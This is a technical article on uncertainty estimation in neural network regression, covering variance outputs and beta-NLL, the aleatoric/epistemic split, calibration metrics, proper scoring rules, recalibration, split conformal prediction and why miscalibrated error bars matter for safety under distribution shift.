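# Uncertainty in Neural Network Regression: Calibration, Safety, and How Kernel Methods Compare with Deep Ensembles and Bayesian Inference

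## What a regression network predicts and where its error comes from

Regression is the task of predicting a number, called the target, from a set of measured inputs. Examples include predicting the strength of a concrete mix from its ingredients, or tomorrow's electricity demand from the weather forecast. A neural network does this with a flexible function that has thousands or millions of adjustable weights. Training changes those weights until the outputs lie close to the known targets in a set of examples. An ordinary network returns one number per input, with no indication of how far off that number may be. The field of uncertainty quantification tries to provide that indication, usually as a predictive distribution, which is a probability distribution for the unknown target at a given input. The width of this distribution indicates how large an error to expect.

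### From a point estimate to an error bar

Most regression networks train on squared error. At a fixed input $x$, the expected squared error of an output $c$ splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}[(y-c)^2 \mid x] = \mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) + (\mathbb{E}[y \mid x] - c)^2 .$$

Only the last term depends on $c$, and it is zero when $c$ equals $\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]$, the average target among all cases that share the input. So the network's output is a point estimate of this conditional mean. The spread of the targets around the mean does not affect the best output. If the mean is 10, the best output is 10 whether the targets at that input run from 9 to 11 or from −40 to 60.

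A network's output can differ from the next observed target because the network has the true curve wrong or because the observation is noisy. *Practical Confidence and Prediction Intervals* writes the total error as the sum of these two errors. A confidence interval describes only the first, which is how far the output may lie from the true curve. A prediction interval accounts for both, so it always encloses the confidence interval.

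In 1994 Nix and Weigend, in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, proposed a network that estimates the noise along with the mean. They added a second output for the variance, with an exponential at the end to keep it positive, and trained both outputs by maximum likelihood. If the targets are Gaussian around the mean $\mu(x)$ with variance $\sigma^2(x)$, the loss for one example is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood (NLL), minus the log of the predictive density at the observed target:

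$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2(x) + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \text{const}.$$

The logarithm penalises wide predictions, and the fraction penalises errors that are large relative to the predicted width. With the mean held fixed, the loss is lowest when $\sigma^2(x)$ equals the average squared error at $x$, so the network can learn the variance from its own squared errors, without separate variance targets.

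Predicting the standard deviation of the noise worked well on an artificial problem where the noise was known. Nix and Weigend trained a network on 1,000 points from a product of two sine waves, with noise that varied with the input, and tested it on 100,000 new points. About 67.0% of the errors fell within one predicted standard deviation and 94.6% within two, compared with 68.3% and 95.4% for an exact Gaussian. The shares fell to 63.1% and 88.0% on new points from real measurements of a laser's fluctuating intensity.

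### How a large variance weakens the fit of the mean

The loss has a defect that appears only in training. Its derivative with respect to the mean is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu(x)-y}{\sigma^2(x)},$$

which is the error divided by the predicted variance. Take a badly fitted point with an error of 2 and a predicted variance of 4, and a well-fitted one with an error of 0.1 and a predicted variance of 0.01. Under squared error the bad point pulls on the mean 20 times as hard as the good one. Under the NLL the pulls are 0.5 and 10, so the good point now pulls 20 times as hard. The variance output has matched the errors correctly in both places, and the effect is that training neglects the region that needs it most.

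*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) shows how severe this problem can be, even on a simple sine curve with almost no noise. A network trained on squared error reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates. With the NLL, part of the curve was still badly wrong after ten million. The network trained with the NLL first fits a nearly straight line and increases its predicted variance to account for the errors. When one part of the curve begins to fit, the variance there shrinks and that part gains weight in training, so the rest has less and less influence. Expressed as an equivalent probability of drawing each point for training, the weight in the poorly fitted region fell to around $10^{-5}$, compared with $10^{-3}$ under uniform sampling.

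Nix and Weigend had seen this coming. They warned that the network would write off points it had not yet learned as "high-noise", and they trained in phases to prevent it: the mean alone, then the variance with the mean frozen, then everything together. The remedy of Seitzer and colleagues is a one-line change to the loss, which they call β-NLL. It multiplies each example's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}(x)$ and treats that factor as a constant when taking the derivative, so the pull on the mean becomes

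$$\frac{\mu(x)-y}{\sigma^{2-2\beta}(x)}.$$

Setting β to 0 gives the NLL, and setting it to 1 gives the mean the same gradient as squared error. At the suggested value of 0.5, the two points in the arithmetic above have equal influence on the predicted mean.

β-NLL recovers some, but not all, of the accuracy lost by training with the NLL. On the energy dataset, one of twelve small tabular problems in the comparison, β-NLL at 0.5 cut the root-mean-square error (RMSE, the typical size of an error) from 2.25 to 1.12, but a network trained on squared error alone reached 0.92. Squared error gave the best mean predictions, or statistically tied for best, on all twelve datasets, compared with seven for β-NLL at 0.5 and five for the NLL. The more worrying result came from predicting how an object moves when an agent acts on it. The NLL network assigned high variance to a fraction of the data and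 in effect stopped fitting it, and that fraction turned out to be the moments of physical interaction, which mattered most.

Researchers are still working on the problem. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) derives the same suppression for datasets in which some target values are rare. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) compares the existing remedies and favours a method from 2023. This method blocks the variance loss from reaching the layers shared with the mean, and rescales the mean's gradient to cancel the division by the variance. *CAAL* (2026) uses it as a baseline under the name Faithful.

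Down-weighting is still appropriate where the data are truly noisy, since outliers there would otherwise distort the fitted curve. Nix and Weigend's mean predictions improved once the variance was included in training, and *Halo* (2026) reports that a variance output, trained with β-NLL, improves forecasts even for users who want only the point estimate. The problem is that, early in training, the loss treats difficult regions the same way as noisy ones.

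### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Uncertainty in regression is usually divided into two kinds, aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in the target that remains however much data of the same kind one collects. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the function itself, which more data would reduce.

To put numbers on the two, one needs more than one candidate function. Let θ stand for the weights of a network, and suppose that several settings of θ, or a whole distribution over them, are compatible with the data. Each setting gives its own mean $\mu_\theta(x)$ and variance $\sigma^2_\theta(x)$. The variance of the combined prediction is then

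$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\sigma^2_\theta(x)] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\mu_\theta(x)],$$

the mean of the variances plus the variance of the means. The identity is exact. The usual reading, which is open to more doubt, takes the mean of the variances as the aleatoric part and the variance of the means as the epistemic part.

A toy problem shows the difference. It has 20 data points, with $x$ drawn between −4 and −2 or between 2 and 4, and $y = x^3$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 3. There are no data between −2 and 2 or beyond ±4. Noisy cubics are a common test problem in this field, and *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2025) uses one to compare the error bands of several methods.

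Within the two intervals, a variance output can learn the noise from the scatter of the points around the curve. But with only 20 points, a flexible network can pass through every one, and the NLL then falls without limit as the predicted variance shrinks towards zero. To guard against this, Nix and Weigend first fitted the variance to the half of the data they had not used to fit the mean.

In the gap, no training point lies near $x = 0$, so no term of the loss contains the variance at that input, and the output there depends on weights fitted to data elsewhere. Valdenegro-Toro and Mori, quoted in ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, call such estimates unreliable away from the data, particularly in regression, where they saw models return a constant variance. A constant would be the correct noise level for the cubic, but it would still be a poor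 error bar because it leaves out the error in the prediction itself. Suppose a network continues from $x = 4$ in a straight line, at the slope the cubic has there. At $x = 6$ it predicts 160, but the true value is 216, so the prediction is off by almost 19 standard deviations of the noise.

The missing width has to come from the variance of the means. Suppose three networks all fit the points and all predict the correct noise variance of 9. At $x = 3$, among the data, their means are 26, 27 and 28, so the total variance is about 9.7, a standard deviation of 3.1. At $x = 0$ their means are −6, 0 and 6, so the total variance is 33, a standard deviation of 5.7, and most of that variance comes from disagreement between the networks. Real networks may not disagree by the right amount, and much of the argument between methods is about whether they do.

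The gap also shows that the phrase "more data would reduce" is imprecise, because the effect of new data depends on where they are collected. A thousand more points from the same two intervals would pin down the curve inside them but leave the middle nearly as uncertain as before, unless we assume a low-degree polynomial. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this for a simple case. A hidden coin flip fixes the label at one input, while every training example comes from another input whose labels are unrelated to the coin. No amount of training data reduces the uncertainty about the flip, but a single observation at the first input removes it. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more samples from the same source will reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere will reduce. The uncertainty in the middle of the cubic is mostly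 of the second kind, so the practical advice is to take measurements in the gap.

### When another measurement removes the noise

Suppose now that the noise in the cubic comes from an instrument that drifts with temperature. The true relation is $y = x^3 + 3z$, where $z$ is the unrecorded temperature in standardised units. To anyone who sees only $x$ and $y$, the data look the same as before, a cubic with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 3. This noise is aleatoric by definition, since collecting more pairs would not shrink it, but it disappears if the temperature is also measured and used as an input.

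Adding the second input lowers aleatoric uncertainty but raises epistemic uncertainty. The 20 points covered two stretches of a line fairly densely, but they are now scattered over a plane, and the network has to learn a function of two inputs from them. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates the same tradeoff with a classification problem, where a second feature separates the overlapping classes but creates empty space between the examples.

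A die roll can also be seen as either random or predictable. Weytjens (2025) observes in *Uncertainty* that anyone who knew the force, angle and friction of the throw could in theory predict the result. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) attributes the difficulty to the word "reducible", whose meaning depends on what one counts as knowledge.

The distinction passes this test only if "data of the same kind" means more rows with the same columns. *JUCAL* (2026) makes this condition explicit by defining aleatoric uncertainty as the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the true distribution of $y$ given $x$. Aleatoric uncertainty therefore depends on the choice of inputs, and the definition doesn't support calling a phenomenon random in itself. A high aleatoric estimate is a reason to stop collecting the same measurements, but it doesn't indicate whether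 a new sensor would help.

### Can the two kinds be separated?

Critics have gone further and argued that the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty fails even with the inputs fixed. Part of the dispute is over definitions. A straight line fitted to the cubic will still have some error after infinitely many points. Some call this error aleatoric, because no amount of data will remove it from that model. The opposite view is that it may count as epistemic, because a richer class of models would remove it. ICLR Blogposts cites the field's standard survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), for this second view.

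The estimates have more serious problems than the definitions. The same review reports that Mucsányi and colleagues computed both quantities with twelve methods and found rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Each quantity was about as useful for the other's intended task as for its own. Their evidence concerns the entropy-based split common in classification.

The most direct evidence for regression comes from Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*. They used a synthetic problem from Rossellini and colleagues (2024), whose left side has almost no noise but a curve that oscillates too fast for the network to follow. Several networks trained on this problem made similar wrong predictions there. The variance of their means stayed low, while the variances they predicted grew to cover the errors. The standard formula therefore gave high noise and little ignorance, when the noise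 was actually low and the ignorance high. This happens because the loss is minimized when the predicted variance equals the average squared error, which is the true noise variance plus the squared error of the mean. Nix and Weigend had used this effect in 1994. They knew that the noise in their laser data was only rounding error, so they used the predicted variance to see where the network fitted badly.

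Responses to the criticism differ in how much of the existing framework they would keep. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) argue that two terms are too few for all the quantities researchers use them to describe. They would start from a decision and its loss, define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action under current beliefs, and call the part that new data is expected to remove reducible. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) keep the familiar measures but derive them from the choice of loss. They also cite Sale and colleagues (2026), who defend the distinction as sound but hold that the current mathematics is inadequate to express it.

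For squared loss, the derivation by Alamri and colleagues yields the mean of the variances, the variance of the means, and the squared distance between the average prediction and the true mean. The variance formula omits this last term, which no model can compute from its own outputs. Near training points, the variance output absorbs much of it, so the total width can be about right even when the split between its parts is wrong, but away from the data nothing absorbs it. For many decisions, the total is enough. In Weytjens's example, a self-driving car should hand control back to the driver whether the problem is sudden snow or an object it has never encountered. The split matters when choosing what to measure next, and the evidence of Jiménez and colleagues is a reason for caution in using it there.

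### Bayes' rule and the three families of methods

Everything above assumed a collection of plausible functions without saying where it comes from. Bayes' rule is the textbook answer. It starts from a prior $p(\theta)$, a distribution over the weights before any data, and multiplies it by the likelihood $p(D \mid \theta)$, the probability that a network with those weights gives to the training data $D$. The result, rescaled so that it sums to one, is the posterior: $p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta)\,p(D \mid \theta)$. To predict at a new input $x^*$, one averages over all settings of the weights in proportion to their posterior probability:

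$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta .$$

For a network with a million weights, this integral has a million dimensions, and Wilson and colleagues note that both it and the posterior can be computed only in the simplest cases. Approximate Bayesian inference over the weights replaces the posterior with something easier to compute, such as a Gaussian around the trained weights. Deep ensembles train several networks from different random starting points and combine their predictions. Gaussian processes define a distribution directly over functions, using a kernel that specifies how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together. The neural tangent kernel is one such kernel, computed from a network's gradients.

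## What calibration means and how it is measured

All three families of methods produce a predictive distribution, and a single observation can almost never prove such a distribution wrong. Suppose a network gives a 90% chance that a concrete sample will have a strength between 30 and 40 megapascals, and the measured strength is 43. The stated probability may be wrong, or this may be one of the 10% of cases expected to fall outside the range. Only many predictions, checked against their outcomes, can show whether the network's probabilities are right. Calibration is the agreement between the stated probabilities and the frequencies observed across those predictions. Bayes' rule does not guarantee calibration in practice. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018) point out in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* that 90% intervals from Bayesian networks often fail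 to contain the target 90% of the time, because the model is wrong or the inference is only approximate.

### Quantiles, coverage and calibration error

Let $F_x(y)$ be the stated probability that the target at input $x$ is at most $y$. Its inverse gives the quantiles, so $F_x^{-1}(0.9)$ is the value that the target should stay below 90% of the time. Kuleshov and colleagues define a calibrated forecaster as one whose quantiles are right at every level:

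$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y \le F_X^{-1}(p)\big) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1].$$

The probability is taken over inputs as well as targets. If the condition holds, the range from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile contains 90% of targets. An interval's coverage is the share of targets it contains. Correct coverage at one level is weaker than calibration, since a model's coverage can be correct at 95% and wrong at 50%, as *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes.

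The probability integral transform (PIT) checks all levels at once. For each test case, the PIT value is $z = F_x(y)$, the predicted probability of a value no larger than the observed one. For a calibrated forecaster, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) explains how to read a histogram of them. A U shape often means the predictive distributions are too narrow, because too many targets land in the tails. A hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means they are biased.

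To reduce the histogram to one number, choose levels $p_1, \dots, p_m$ and let $\hat p_j$ be the share of test targets at or below their $p_j$ quantile. The calibration error (ECE) is the average gap:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} |\hat p_j - p_j| .$$

Papers use different formulas for calibration error. Kuleshov and colleagues add up the squared gaps, while others average them. For a Gaussian forecast whose stated standard deviation is half the true one, checked at the nine levels from 10% to 90%, the average gap is 0.10, the sum of squared gaps is 0.11 and the average squared gap is 0.013. Calibration errors from two papers are therefore comparable only if the formulas match. Because of chance, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will have an ECE of about 0.03 with 100 test points.

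### A calibrated forecast can be useless

Gneiting and colleagues simulated a simple weather model. Each day the model draws a number $\mu$ from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the target from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees $\mu$ and predicts that second distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores $\mu$ and every day predicts the target's overall distribution, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2.

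Both forecasters are calibrated. Over 10,000 simulated days, the ideal forecaster's 90% intervals contained 90.0% of targets and the climatological forecaster's contained 90.7%. But the climatological forecaster gives the same interval every day, about −2.33 to 2.33, so its forecasts don't show whether a given day is unusual. That interval has a 98% chance of containing the target when $\mu$ is 0 and a 25% chance when $\mu$ is 3. These departures from 90% average out over many days.

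The two forecasters differ in sharpness, which is how narrow their predictive distributions are. The 90% intervals had an average width of 3.29 for the ideal forecaster and 4.65 for the climatological one. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so one can measure it without observing any targets, and increase it simply by shrinking every variance. Gneiting and colleagues therefore propose maximising sharpness subject to calibration.

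Accuracy is a third property. The climatological forecaster has an RMSE of 1.41, compared with 1 for the ideal forecaster, so here the less sharp forecast is also less accurate. But a forecaster that predicts a mean of $\mu$ and half the true standard deviation has the best possible RMSE and is badly calibrated.

A flat PIT histogram can hide worse problems than a lack of information. Gneiting and colleagues discuss an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, in which a forecaster picks one of three faulty forecasts at random each day. The first has a mean that is 0.5 too high, the second has a mean that is 0.5 too low, and the third has the right mean but a variance of 1.69. Every forecast is wrong, yet the observed frequencies stay within 0.0032 of the stated probabilities.

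### Average, group and individual calibration

These examples satisfy, or nearly satisfy, the definition because the definition averages over inputs. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, order the alternatives from weakest to strongest. Average calibration is the definition above. Group calibration requires the same agreement within each group chosen in advance, such as men and women. Without group calibration, the target could lie below the predicted median for every man and above it for every woman, and the average would still look right. Individual calibration requires agreement at every input.

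Average calibration is easy to test because it needs only a set of fresh examples. Group calibration needs enough examples in each group. Individual calibration cannot be tested for a deterministic forecaster, one that always gives the same distribution for the same input. Zhao and colleagues prove that any test that sometimes passes such a forecaster will pass it at least as often under some other distribution of outcomes for which it is badly wrong at every input.

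Inputs made of continuous measurements almost never repeat, so a dataset holds one target per input. The targets could be fixed numbers with no noise that vary between neighbouring inputs exactly as noise would make them. No finite sample can distinguish this case from one with real noise, yet a forecaster that gives the correct spread for the noisy case is wrong at every input in the noiseless one. The same difficulty affects calibration on every sufficiently large group at once, when nobody has specified the groups beforehand.

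One solution is to assume that similar inputs have similar target distributions. Zhao and colleagues object that such assumptions are hard to verify and help less as the number of inputs grows. They propose forecasters that add randomness to each prediction, so that the stated quantile falls above or below the target with the right frequency even at a fixed input. This property is weaker than it sounds, because averaging several of the random forecasts destroys it and, for most problems, a useless randomised forecaster can satisfy it.

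Auto-calibration is a more practical compromise. It requires that, among all cases that receive the same predictive distribution, the targets follow that distribution. *Nonparametric Distribution Regression Re-calibration* (2026) motivates this with a self-driving car whose model is overconfident in fog and too cautious in clear weather. The PIT values can be uniform overall even though the forecasts issued in fog fail when examined separately. Unlike individual calibration, auto-calibration can be tested, and Widmann and colleagues published a general test in 2021. However, a forecaster can still be auto-calibrated without being informative, as the climatological forecaster is.

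### Scoring calibration and sharpness together

A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty once the target is known. It is proper if a forecaster minimises the expected penalty by stating the target's true distribution, and strictly proper if every other distribution gives a higher expected penalty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that a plausible rule can easily be improper. One criterion in use at the time added the squared error of the mean to the stated variance, so a forecaster could always lower the penalty by stating a variance of zero.

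The NLL is strictly proper. For a Gaussian forecast it is the loss given earlier, with the constant $\tfrac12\log 2\pi$ included when values are reported. The main alternative is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces to Matheson and Winkler in 1976. It is the squared distance between the stated cumulative distribution and a step at the observed target, summed over all values:

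$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(t) - \mathbf{1}\{t \ge y\}\big)^2\, dt = \mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'| ,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The CRPS has the same unit as the target, and for a forecast with no spread it equals the absolute error. This makes it possible to compare an ordinary network with a probabilistic one.

The simulated weather model shows how the measures behave. Let three forecasters know $\mu$ and give standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 2, when the truth is 1, and let a fourth give the overall distribution. Their exact expected values are:

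| Forecast | RMSE | Width of 95% interval | Coverage | ECE | NLL | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.96 | 67% | 0.10 | 2.23 | 0.61 |
| Standard deviation 1 (true) | 1.00 | 3.92 | 95% | 0 | 1.42 | 0.56 |
| Standard deviation 2 | 1.00 | 7.84 | 99.99% | 0.10 | 1.74 | 0.66 |
| Overall distribution | 1.41 | 5.54 | 95% | 0 | 1.77 | 0.80 |

Halving the standard deviation and doubling it give the same ECE, so this measure does not separate overconfidence from caution. The NLL does. For a stated standard deviation $s$, its expected value is

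$$\tfrac12\log 2\pi + \log s + \frac{1}{2s^2},$$

which rises with $1/s^2$ when $s$ is too small but only with $\log s$ when it is too large. Halving costs 0.81 above the best possible value and doubling costs 0.32. With a factor of four, the NLL is 7.53 for the overconfident forecast and 2.34 for the cautious one.

The CRPS reverses this ranking, penalising the doubled standard deviation slightly more than the halved one. Even a stated standard deviation of zero would incur a penalty of only 0.80, the mean absolute error. Two papers can therefore rank an overconfident method and a cautious one in opposite orders even though both use a strictly proper score. The NLL is more relevant where overconfidence is the greater danger, but it penalises extreme errors so heavily that a few of them can dominate the average. Forecasters can also exploit the NLL when targets take only certain values, by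 placing very tall, thin spikes of density on those values. Gneiting and Raftery report that this happened in a 2005 forecasting competition.

The last two rows of the table have almost the same NLL for different reasons. *Nonparametric Distribution Regression Re-calibration* splits the expected value of any strictly proper score into the sum of a calibration error (in the sense of auto-calibration), a term for information in the input that the forecast leaves out, and the aleatoric uncertainty. Here the aleatoric part of the NLL is 1.42. The excess of 0.32 for the doubled standard deviation is entirely calibration error, which correcting the variance would remove. The excess of 0.35 for the overall distribution is entirely missing information, which no adjustment to the forecast after training will recover.

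### Rescaling variances and quantiles

The simplest repair after training multiplies every predicted standard deviation by one factor. One sets aside a calibration set that the network did not train on, divides each error by its predicted standard deviation, and takes the root mean square of the results:

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(y_i-\mu(x_i))^2}{\sigma^2(x_i)}} .$$

This is also the factor that minimises the Gaussian NLL on the calibration set. For the forecaster above that gave 0.5, the factor is about 2, which is the right correction. *Uncertainty Aware AFM-IR Hyperspectral Cube Reconstruction via Convolutional-Attentive Conditional Neural Processes* (2026) uses this method for a network that reconstructs microscope images, and holds back 30% of the measured positions to compute the factor. The predicted means stay the same. The method assumes that errors at the held-back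 positions are typical of errors elsewhere.

Rescaling a model's predicted uncertainties by a single factor can make its forecasts sharper as well as better calibrated. In *Model-independent calibration of gamma-ray bursts with Bayesian neural networks* (2026), rescaling cut the average calibration gap from 0.09 to 0.02 and the mean predicted variance from 0.264 to 0.126, so the original network had been too cautious. But one factor cannot correct a model that is too cautious in some places and overconfident in others. *Beyond Car Sharing* (2026), which predicts the computing capacity available in vehicles, found that no single factor suited all levels of volatility. It also tuned its factor to the 95% interval, and most of the remaining error was at intermediate confidence levels.

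Quantile recalibration, the method of Kuleshov and colleagues, corrects each probability level separately. For each $p$, it computes the share $R(p)$ of calibration targets that fall at or below their predicted $p$ quantile, then replaces the predicted probability $F_x(y)$ with $R(F_x(y))$. If only 80 of 100 targets fall at or below their predicted 95% quantile, that value becomes the 80% quantile. Kuleshov and colleagues fit $R$ with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases. The corrected forecast need not be Gaussian, so the method can correct the shape of the distribution as well as its width.

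On each of eight small UCI datasets, recalibration lowered the calibration error of an approximate Bayesian network, in one case from 0.205 to 0.017. It helped Bayesian linear regression on six of the eight. The recalibrated network also had a lower calibration error than a deep ensemble on all eight, but the ensemble was not recalibrated, so the comparison favours the network.

Quantile recalibration applies the same map $R$ to every prediction, so it has the same limits as average calibration. In *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (2026), it improved overall calibration but left severe errors within each of five ranges of the outcome. A separate correction for those ranges removed most of the errors but made overall calibration slightly worse. Applying quantile recalibration afterwards reversed that decline.

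A theorem in *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes a more extreme case. Two kinds of situation have the same predicted median, which is much too high in only one of them. A check that groups cases by predicted median cannot separate the two, so it detects only their average error. To correct that average, any recalibration map must move to a different quantile level, where the two predictions differ. The average error then disappears, but the check can now separate the two kinds of situation, and the error it measures within each group is almost as large as possible. This error comes from a fault that was present before recalibration and that recalibration did not repair.

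### Split conformal prediction

The repairs so far are right only in the limit of a large calibration set. Split conformal prediction gives a guarantee for a finite one, whatever the quality of the model. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the procedure for a target coverage of $1-\alpha$:

1. Split the data into a training part and a calibration part with $n_1$ examples.
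2. Train any regression model $\hat\mu$ on the training part.
3. Compute the absolute error $R_i = |y_i - \hat\mu(x_i)|$ for each calibration example.
4. Sort these errors and let $\hat q$ be the one in position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n_1+1)\rceil$, counting from the smallest.
5. For a new input $x$, report the interval from $\hat\mu(x)-\hat q$ to $\hat\mu(x)+\hat q$.

With 99 calibration examples and a target of 90%, $\hat q$ is the 90th smallest error. A new case adds a 100th error. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the others, its error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90. The argument assumes nothing about the model, the noise or the shape of the distribution, so a poor model still reaches the target coverage, but with wider intervals. If the target is 95% and there are fewer than 19 calibration examples, the required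 rank is beyond the end of the list and the interval is infinite.

The guarantee assumes only exchangeability, which means that the calibration examples and the new case would be equally likely in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The guarantee no longer applies if there is a trend over time or the kind of inputs changes.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets, and a particular set of 99 points can easily give a true coverage of 87% or 93%. It is also an average over inputs. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose 95% intervals for the effect of a drug are wrong for every patient under 25 but cover more than 95% of older patients, which keeps the average at 95%. The basic procedure is prone to this kind of failure because all its intervals have the same width. Suppose the standard deviation of the noise is 1 for half the inputs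 and 3 for the other half, and the model predicts the mean exactly. A 90% conformal interval then extends about 3.85 on either side of the prediction, which covers nearly 100% of targets in the low-noise half and 80% in the high-noise half.

Dividing each error by a predicted standard deviation before sorting gives intervals that are wider where the network predicts more noise. The network's own uncertainty therefore matters even if a conformal step follows, because that step sets the average coverage but the network's variances determine how interval width varies across inputs.

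Without further assumptions, no method can turn the average guarantee into one that holds for every input. Barber and colleagues restate a result of Vovk and of Lei and Wasserman: an interval that guarantees its coverage at every input, for every possible distribution, must have infinite expected length at almost every input whose exact value has probability zero. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for the conditional mean and median.

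Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker requirement, 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude solution is to use 99.5% intervals for everyone, which are 43% wider than 95% intervals if the errors are Gaussian. If only 0.5% of all cases fail, the failure rate in any such group is at most 5%, even if every failure falls in that group. They prove that no method can do essentially better than constructions of this kind. Better results are possible if the guarantee has to hold only for a limited class of groups, such as patients who resemble one another, and Barber and colleagues adapt the split procedure to that case.

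### How well the repairs work

*A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression* (Dheur and Ben Taieb, 2023), the largest study of the subject at the time, compared these repairs with training methods that penalise miscalibration directly. It used 57 tabular datasets, with between 135 and 50,000 examples each, and three kinds of network. Two kinds output a mixture of three Gaussians, one trained on the NLL and the other on the CRPS, and the third output 64 quantiles. None was an ensemble or a Bayesian network.

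The average calibration gap was high on many datasets, but the paper is inconsistent about how many. It reports a p-value of zero for most datasets, which should mean that the test rejected calibration on most of them, but it also reports 11 rejections out of 57. The comparison between repairs does not depend on this count.

Correcting predictions after training gave significantly better calibration than adding a penalty during training. For the mixture networks, these corrections also gave a worse CRPS than the penalties, partly because Dheur and Ben Taieb limited the strength of each penalty so that the CRPS rose by at most 10% on validation data. A recalibration map made of straight segments raised the NLL considerably, while a smooth map did not. Combining a penalty with a correction did not significantly improve calibration and worsened both the CRPS and the NLL.

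The study also explains why quantile recalibration works so well on the average measure. Dividing the counts in $R$ by $n_1+1$ instead of $n_1$ turns quantile recalibration into a form of conformal prediction that uses PIT values in place of absolute errors. It then has conformal prediction's finite-sample guarantee, which holds only on average.

*Nonparametric Distribution Regression Re-calibration* aims for auto-calibration instead. Its method replaces each forecast with an estimate of how targets were distributed when the model issued similar forecasts. It measures similarity with a kernel on pairs of predictive distributions, which is close to 1 when the distributions nearly coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For a new forecast, a regression called a conditional kernel mean embedding uses this kernel to give each calibration target a weight. The method then corrects the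 weights so that they are non-negative and sum to one, and the weighted targets form the new predictive distribution. The method assumes no particular form for the error, so it can widen the forecasts issued in fog and narrow those issued in clear weather, provided that the original forecasts for the two differ.

The experiments covered nine UCI datasets, a bicycle-rental dataset and a synthetic one, with three neural models and a random forest. On most datasets, apart from the smallest, the test of Widmann and colleagues found evidence against auto-calibration for the original models and for the two older correction methods, one of which was quantile recalibration. It generally found no such evidence against the new method. Quantile recalibration was still the best at making PIT values uniform, the property it targets.

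The effect on the overall score was mixed. For a network with a single Gaussian output, the new method cut the CRPS by 58% on the naval dataset and 23% on energy, but raised it by 28% on yacht and 15% on housing, the two smallest datasets. It probably did worse on these because the new distribution can put probability only on targets in the calibration set, and yacht has only about 55 of them. When the researchers instead added the calibration data to the training set and skipped recalibration, the Gaussian network had the best CRPS on six of the eleven datasets, and the new method had the best on the other five.

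## Why miscalibrated uncertainty is a safety problem

A wrong error bar becomes dangerous when a decision depends on it, such as whether a car brakes, a pump delivers a drug or a case goes to a human expert. In their policy brief on uncertainty in machine learning, *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2024) describe the goal as a system that is useful where it performs well and harmless where it does not. An autonomous vehicle, for example, could sound an alarm in a scenario it cannot handle.

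The safety argument has three premises:

1. Deployed models meet inputs unlike their training data, and their errors there are often larger.
2. A person or a machine acts on the stated uncertainty, for example by braking, deferring to someone else or withholding a dose.
3. On unfamiliar inputs, the stated uncertainty may not rise along with the error.

If all three hold, the safeguard stays off in the cases that most need it.

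### How well the premises hold

The first premise has the most support. A self-driving car trained in San Francisco will encounter snow in Boston, and an eye-scan classifier may be used at a hospital with different cameras. Rudner and Toner note that engineers can prepare for a change they foresee, such as the snow, but that nobody can list all the changes in advance. An unfamiliar input raises the risk of a large error but does not guarantee one, since a network sometimes extrapolates correctly.

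The third premise is also about risk. The gap in the noisy cubic showed that nothing in training forces the predicted variance to be large where there are no data, so a model that is well calibrated in the laboratory may be poorly calibrated on different data. Even the guarantee of conformal prediction assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, and Rudner and Toner point out that the applications where people most want reliable uncertainty estimates are the ones that violate this assumption.

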